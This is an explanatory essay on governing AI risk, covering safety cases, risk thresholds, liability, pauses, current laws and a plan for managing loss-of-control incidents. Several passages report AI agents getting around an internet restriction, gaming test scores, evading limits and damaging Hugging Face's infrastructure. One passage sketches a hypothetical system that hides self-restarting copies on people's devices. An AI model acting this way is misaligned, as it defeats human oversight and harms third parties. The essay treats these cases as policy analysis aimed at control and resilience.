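Evaluators usually look for signs of danger, and a company may go ahead if they find none. A safety case requires the developer to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a reviewer checks the argument for flaws. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

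The bank could make a fairly good safety case for its agent, and a reviewer could challenge it, without either knowing anything about the agent's goals. Suppose the bank claims that the agent can't lose more than €1 million before staff stop it. The payment system refuses any payment over €5,000 and accepts at most 20 payments a minute, and staff have always stopped the agent within seven minutes in surprise drills. The largest loss would then be 5,000 × 20 × 7, or €700,000. The reviewer might ask whether any drill was held at three in the morning, or whether the agent could open a second connection and double its payment rate.

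A safety case for a frontier model is much harder to make. Its developer could argue that the model couldn't cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it will no longer apply once models become capable enough. Nobody yet knows how to show that a highly capable model wouldn't try.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. Daniel's company relaxed its payment limit for much the same reason.

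### How safe is safe enough?

A reviewer who accepts a safety case has to decide how much risk to tolerate. British nuclear regulators have long treated a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

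Aircraft designers follow a stricter rule that a failure that would cause a crash should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault should be able to bring down the aircraft. Nobody can test a new aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of its parts and add backups.

This approach suits the bank's agent quite well. To be 95% confident that the agent makes a given error less than once in a million payments, testers need to see about three million payments without that error, which takes a day and a half at two million payments a day.

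The calculation works badly for a frontier model because it assumes that the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, which is what people doubt. Two copies of one model also share the same faults, so having one check the other is a weaker safeguard than a second engine on an aircraft.

There is also no agreed limit on the tolerable chance of a global disaster. Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year. If that loss would kill nearly everyone, the risk to each person would be four times the British limit even if his estimate were a hundred times too high. But his figure is one person's judgement, whereas nuclear regulators can check many of their calculations against decades of data on pumps and valves. The comparison is a good reason to demand better evidence from developers, but it can't show that they have broken a safety limit.

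### Liability, licences and pauses

The RBI's draft would make a bank accountable for the results of every model it uses, including those it buys. That would give the bank a reason to check a vendor's claims. Who should bear the loss from a mistake is a separate question. Sakhuja points out that India's planned register of agents would show which agent made the mistake, but not whether the bank, the AI provider, the merchant, the payment app or the customer should pay for it.

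Liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth. Many countries partly address this problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance, but they often cap the operator's liability too, so taxpayers or victims may have to cover the rest.

A licence lets a regulator refuse permission before any harm occurs. The Finnish and Norwegian call comes close to this. Its supporters want the law to keep systems that fail safety tests off the market, according to Hindustan Times. Licences are plausible for the few companies that train frontier models, but for calendar assistants they would cost far more than the harm they prevented.

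Licensing can also fail if the regulator relies too heavily on the company. American officials let Boeing's own employees handle much of the safety approval for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded the plane.

A pause is the most severe of these measures, and AI companies have already paused some of their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August "on its own judgement, and then moved on," as The New Indian Express puts it. SC Media reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, but OpenAI restarted it two days later. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around an internet restriction, and said it would resume once it was confident in its extra safeguards. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

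War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's calls to slow down could become "performative restraint". OpenAI did report that the pauses delayed research and led to large engineering costs. But people outside the companies could not predict what would start a pause or check whether the reason for it still applied.

A company could commit in advance, in writing, to stop all training with tools whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission, and to restart only after an outside evaluator has confirmed the cause and the repair. Under such a rule, nobody at OpenAI would have needed to understand the significance of what staff saw in late May, as long as someone had reported that an agent had used the internet.

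If recording an incident can trigger an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to look too closely for incidents. Such triggers therefore work much better if outsiders can see the records themselves.

### What do the current rules cover?

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Most large developers signed it, but Meta refused. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring don't apply until December 2027. These requirements include human oversight and a way to stop the system.

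California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they only use internally, which few of these rules cover. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law, also in effect since January 2026, regulates AI in employment. Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate against applicants or workers, and they must disclose when they use it in decisions such as hiring. That law could help the woman with a gap in her CV, but it doesn't affect whether anybody can stop an agent.

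The RBI's guidance is still a draft. Comments closed on 24 July, and Mint's *RBI proposes greater customer control for fraud prevention* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 23 November. Without waiting for regulators, several banks in the United States are restricting what their own AI agents can reach and reviewing how to stop them, Hindustan Times reports.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards within the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies choose their own auditors, and there is no common testing method.

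They agreed on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord remains voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

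| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Facts it responds to | Facts it largely ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force, Code voluntary | Severity, autonomy, access, reversibility | Ease of detection inside the developer |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Severity, autonomy, detection (through reports) | Access, reversibility |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Severity, autonomy, detection (through reports) | Access, reversibility |
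| Illinois's employment law | In force | Severity for workers, detection (through notices) | Autonomy, access, reversibility |
| RBI's draft guidance | Pending | Autonomy, severity, detection, some access | Reversibility, apart from backup plans |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Access, severity, detection | Autonomy, reversibility |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Detection | The other four, unless the company acts on a report |
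| Company pauses | Voluntary | Access and severity, after an incident | Detection, since somebody must notice the incident first |

Most of these rules barely address whether harm can be undone, though irreversible harm is one of the best reasons to act early. Coverage under the frontier laws also depends largely on how much computing power went into training a model. That is a reasonable rough guide to what the model can do, but a small model with the password to a company's bank account can fall outside these laws. Rules for particular industries, like the RBI's, cover such cases better.

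### What to do once control is lost

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse. He argues that the right response depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

If it isn't, he recommends circuit-breakers, which automatically disconnect systems from one another and can be quickly reset by people. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. For the two agents that billed and paid each other all night, a circuit-breaker might block the fourth payment to any supplier within 24 hours. It should also fail safe, so that the agents are disconnected if the breaker stops working.

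Automatic breakers will sometimes trip when nothing is wrong. If each false alarm costs a company €1,000 and a real runaway would cost €200,000, the breaker is worth having if there are fewer than 200 false alarms for every real runaway. For a breaker that cuts off a country's electricity, a single false alarm could be a disaster, which is why Gruetzemacher would almost never automate the most drastic measures.

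If an AI system resists, he wants people to escalate deliberately, with more senior approval for each step, and to keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that it worked. He sorts the measures into three classes by the severity of the incident:

- **Class 0** measures disrupt no more than a single data centre. Staff might watch a system more closely or isolate it.
- **Class 1** measures restrict important infrastructure. Authorities might shut down parts of the cloud or cut network connections.
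- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity over a wide area, and accept catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

No one should use a class of measures unless the incident is about as harmful as the measures themselves. Class 2 measures could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control over its future.

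Stopping an AI system's activity doesn't necessarily remove the system. In one hypothetical scenario, a system hides copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts it when the emergency measures end. Officials would have to find those copies before restoring the networks. One proposal is to build another AI to find them, but it might need to be as unrestricted as the original system.

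The plan's main practical difficulty is deciding which kind of incident is happening. In July, OpenAI's agents were pursuing a higher test score, not trying to overthrow human control, which might suggest a circuit-breaker. But they were also looking for ways around restrictions, so a quick reset could have let them carry on. Gruetzemacher leaves out how people would detect and verify an incident, and he acknowledges that the boundaries between his classes are vague. He also says little about international coordination, although no government could handle a system with copies in several countries alone without violating another's sovereignty.

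Circuit-breakers are worth preparing now because they are cheap and familiar. Plans for escalation are harder to justify to voters, but officials will make better decisions about shutting down a network if they have already worked out who may order a shutdown and which hospitals would lose service.

### Too much for harmless software, too little for the worst case

People who run small businesses complain, often fairly, that rules written for dangerous AI also cover harmless software. Under the RBI's draft, a spreadsheet that calculates loan rates counts as a model if a bank uses the result to set its rates. The bank would have to list it, have it checked independently, and keep it on record for at least ten years after retiring it. A small cooperative bank with 60 such spreadsheets would need 120 working days for the checks if each took two days.

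The RBI says the effort should match a bank's size and a model's risk, so the checks could be much lighter for most spreadsheets. A better rule might exempt any system that can't act on its own and whose mistakes people would easily notice and reverse. The exemption should end when the system gains new access. Otherwise Tondapu's assistant would still be exempt as a calendar reader after its owner gave it a bank card.

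The opposite complaint, that these measures wouldn't stop the worst case, is correct. A system capable enough to deceive its evaluators, escape its sandbox and persuade staff to help it would get past most of them, and a developer in a country without such rules wouldn't have to adopt them at all. But the proportionality test doesn't require one measure to deal with every danger. Spending limits are worth having if they prevent ordinary losses.

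The complaint changes what counts as proportionate for frontier models. Someone who thinks the next model will probably escape can accept the three tests and still support a halt, because she thinks no milder measure would work, while someone who thinks escape is very unlikely will reject a halt under the same tests because of its cost. Applying the tests makes it clear that they disagree about how likely escape is, but can't settle that question.

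Gruetzemacher thinks building resilience is a more practical way to reduce the danger than slowing AI down, which is politically difficult, or solving alignment, which may not be possible in time. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, though they are much less worried about a takeover. Gruetzemacher would rely partly on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that cannot be overridden through a network, and could require two people to be physically present for a restart.

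An AI system would then have to rely on riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it. A takeover would still be possible, and Gruetzemacher admits that somebody would first have to list all the weaknesses to close, with no obvious organisation to do it. Many of the protections would also have little effect unless most countries adopted them.

The other part of a proportionate response is making emergency measures less harmful. If a country has stores of food and medicine and backup power for its hospitals, its leaders can cut off a network with fewer casualties, so they are more likely to do it when they need to. These preparations would also help in a flood or a cyberattack by people, so they are easy to justify even to someone who thinks AI will never escape human control.

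This makes resilience the best-value measure against very uncertain dangers. But it doesn't replace restrictions on the companies that create the risk, because it often leaves other people to pay. Hugging Face recovered from OpenAI's agents within days, but according to The New Indian Express it then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. With a better sandbox, the company running the test would have borne that cost instead.
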